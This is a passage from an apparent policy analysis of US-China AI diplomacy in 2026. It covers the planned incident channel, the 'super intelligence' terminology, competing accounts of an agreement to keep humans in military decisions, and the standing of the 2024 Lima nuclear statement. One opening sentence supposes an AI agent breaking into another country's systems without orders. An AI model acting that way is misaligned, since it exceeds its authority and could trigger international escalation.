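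The incident channel had no precedent in the texts of 2023 and 2024, and it could help with control risk in a way that a statement of principle cannot. If an AI agent in one country broke into systems in the other without orders, the first country's government could quickly explain that it was not an attack. According to CCTV, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, compared the idea with the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington. That hotline, which actually carried written messages, opened in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

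Nobody has said publicly what would count as an AI incident. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel may not exist yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that as far as he knew it was already operating, but a month later Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

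The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Analysts quoted in the article thought these modest steps mattered more than the lack of a breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders.

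CCTV's programme in early October is the exception to China's habit of leaving out the Lima statement. It presented the new dialogue as the latest in a series that began in San Francisco in 2023 and continued in Geneva and Lima. It also repeated the sentences on the decision to use nuclear weapons and on military AI. It credited these to "the two heads of state" without naming Biden, much as the Justice Department had left out Obama's name in 2017. The state broadcaster does not speak for the Foreign Ministry, but its editors evidently saw no political risk in reminding viewers of Lima once Trump had agreed to talks.

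### What "super intelligence" means

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that far surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, including systems already in use. On 29 September Trump ordered the government to adopt the new term and stop recognising "artificial intelligence", according to CCTV. He said "artificial" suggested something fake, whereas the technology was real.

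The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Beijing's list of results, issued at almost the same time, has "AI" wherever the American list has "SI", and Chinese officials have continued to use "AI" since. Either Xi agreed out of politeness and his officials then ignored the agreement, or the White House described Trump's proposal as an agreement.

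The new term makes it harder to connect American policy with earlier texts. A search of US documents for "artificial intelligence" will miss much of what the government has issued since September 2026, and a search for "SI" will find nothing earlier. The June order, the Bletchley Declaration, both Lima readouts and the two UN resolutions of 2024 use only the old term.

The larger problem is scope. If an American official promises that people will keep control of SI, the promise now covers all AI. A later government that dropped Trump's vocabulary could read it in the ordinary sense and apply it only to machines far more capable than people. A statement about such machines could also be misread as covering all AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence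 with great interest but had not gone into a definition. His account leaves unclear whether they had discussed AI in general or machines that might one day outthink people. Only the second subject would have come close to the most serious worries at Bletchley.

### Shenzhen in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described what Washington wanted from the third meeting. He said the two countries would keep competing but expected to exchange good practice in "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which quotes the speech, adds that in September Trump had still been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

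Bessent's sentence is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than to the Lima statement because it concerns AI as a whole and links human control to the testing of frontier models, as governments did in 2023. He named neither text in the quoted remarks, and he was describing what officials expected to discuss, not making a commitment.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, without any list of them. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

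The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and that Xi wanted concrete action on what they had already settled. In Xinhua's Russian edition, Xi also says that the two countries should coordinate more, prevent risks from AI and ensure that AI always stays under human control. As in September, the readout presents these as Xi's words about what the two countries ought to do, not as something that Trump accepted.

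Bessent gave the American account a day later, telling CNBC in an interview after his return to Washington that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

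Bessent described the agreement in three ways during the interview. He first said it covered "any military decisions", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not. Bessent did not explain who decides which actions or operations are major.

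"Involved" is weaker than "control", the 2024 verb, because a person involved in a decision might only confirm what a machine recommends or pass on its order, without the power to refuse. Bessent's first version even presupposes that SI makes the decision.

| Occasion | Whose words | What they cover | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 Nov 2024 | Both governments, in separate readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "human control" |
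| Washington, 24 Sept 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | AI in general | "human control" |
| New York, 10 Nov 2026 | Bessent, on what the talks would cover | AI in general | "human judgment firmly in command" |
| Shenzhen, 19 Nov 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese readout | AI in general | Human control |
| CNBC, 20 Nov 2026 | Bessent, on what both leaders agreed | Military decisions, or only major ones | Humans "involved" |

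If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement in one way, by including conventional war. It also covers the use of nuclear weapons, since no military action is more serious. Bessent was a cabinet member who had travelled with the president, so his account is good evidence of how Washington saw the meeting.

Bessent's account is weaker evidence of what Xi agreed to. Beijing had much to gain from reporting that Trump accepted limits on military AI, yet the Chinese readout does not mention it. The two governments had also differed over the term "super intelligence" two months earlier, when the White House announced a shared position that Chinese documents did not reflect. Perhaps Xi repeated his usual line about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent later applied their exchange to military decisions. That would explain why the two accounts are similar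 but do not match.

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders could have put it in writing on the day they met in Shenzhen, when they and Putin adopted a declaration repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have fitted easily in that declaration.

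### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. Neither government seems to have since announced a separate session of the dialogue with a list of delegates and a summary like the one the White House issued after Geneva.

The leaders' own conversation may have counted as the exchange. Before the summit, the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) called the new forum a "Shenzhen dialogue", and Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance it. The September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that officials counted the talks in New York as the first. If so, both governments kept their word, but a few minutes' talk between presidents who also had trade and Taiwan to discuss can't replace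 a meeting of specialists on how to test models.

Officials could also have met without publicity. Private talks might be more useful, because technical staff can admit weaknesses that they would have to deny in public. But other governments would be unable to tell whether the dialogue was active.

### Trump's rejection of global rules

Trump continued to oppose international regulation of AI. At the APEC meeting on 19 November, the day he met Xi, he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) by EconoTimes. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

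His position is consistent with the talks because the dialogue and the incident channel create no rules for companies, involve no international body and leave each government free to act as it likes. American diplomats had told the UN in 2025 that they would discuss military AI with other countries outside the organization, and the talks with Beijing are an example. Bessent therefore did not contradict Trump by announcing an agreement on humans in military decisions a day after Trump had rejected global regulation.

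On 28 September Guo Jiakun of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China attached importance to the UN's central role in governing AI and was also ready to continue its dialogue with Washington. The two governments' preferences therefore overlap only on bilateral talks, so they can cooperate only there. Among the texts of 2023 and 2024, this favours the bilateral Lima statement over Bletchley and the UN resolutions, which depend on many governments working together.

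### What the 2024 statement is worth now

The AI passages that the two governments published in September and November do not mention Lima. People who still see value in the statement give different reasons, and the record of the three meetings supports some of these better than others.

Jake Sullivan saw the Lima statement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build. Two years later, Washington and Beijing have a dialogue and perhaps an incident channel. If Trump and Xi also agreed to keep people in all major military decisions, they have extended the principle much as one would hope. But neither government referred to the statement when taking these steps, though CCTV linked it to the new talks, and the officials who proposed the dialogue presented it as a way of reporting incidents. Sullivan's view is plausible, but there is little evidence that the statement caused the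 later steps.

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, has suggested that the leaders could reaffirm the statement. Three meetings passed without a written reaffirmation, even though the statement is only a short sentence, Xi has already accepted it, and the Trump administration restated its substance in October 2025, in the joint explanation with Britain and France. Trump has also shown that he will repeat an old nuclear principle. He and Xi expected to have a fourth opportunity in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the obstacle is Beijing's reluctance to discuss its nuclear command system, a better relationship between the presidents may not remove it.

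MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the statement as parallel restraint. In their view, neither country gave anything up in exchange for the other's promise, so neither promise depended on what the other side did. The form of the statement supports this reading, since the two governments published separate summaries and set no conditions. The reading also fits Washington's later conduct. The US repeated its own commitment in 2025 without asking anything of China, and Bessent said that the agreement he described in Shenzhen had "nothing to do with competition".

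On this interpretation, Beijing's silence does not release Washington from its promise, and a quarrel over chips or Taiwan need not affect either country's commitment. But a restraint each country would have chosen anyway is worth less to the other. It could also weaken under pressure. If Chinese commanders came to believe that American systems could detect and answer an attack within seconds, they would be tempted to automate their own systems, whatever the original reason for their restraint.

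Lonergan reads Xi's September statement that AI must stay under human control as an echo of the 2024 agreement. The two share vocabulary, but Xi's Shanghai speech in July and his own 2023 Initiative are likelier sources for a Chinese readout. Xi also did not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the whole subject of the 2024 sentence. The shared wording therefore shows that Beijing is comfortable with the general idea of human control, but it doesn't show that Beijing was recalling a particular promise.

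The Chinese columnist Chen Xia, who expected only "toothless" clauses from the September talks, came close to saying that such statements change nothing. Lonergan thinks the new dialogue and channel matter as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the danger of accidental escalation. She acknowledges that they have no means of enforcement or verification, do not restrain innovation in either country and leave the balance of AI power unchanged.

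The sceptic can also point to a recent case in which human involvement almost failed to prevent a mistake. In September CNN reported that the US military had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. In CCTV's account, the analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and an officer discovered the error only just before the operation. People had been involved at every stage. Bessent's version of the agreement would have allowed the boarding, and the Lima sentence would not have applied to it.

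The sceptic is right so far about observable conduct. No one has identified a weapon, procedure or budget that either country changed because of the 2024 statement. The United States already had stricter rules when Biden made it, and China has published none since. The argument against the sceptic is that governments can use a statement later. Either country could cite the Lima sentence if the other began to hand nuclear decisions to machines, as American officials cited the 2015 promise on hacking. But officials would have to be willing to quote it, and neither government's officials did so in public during the three meetings of 2026.
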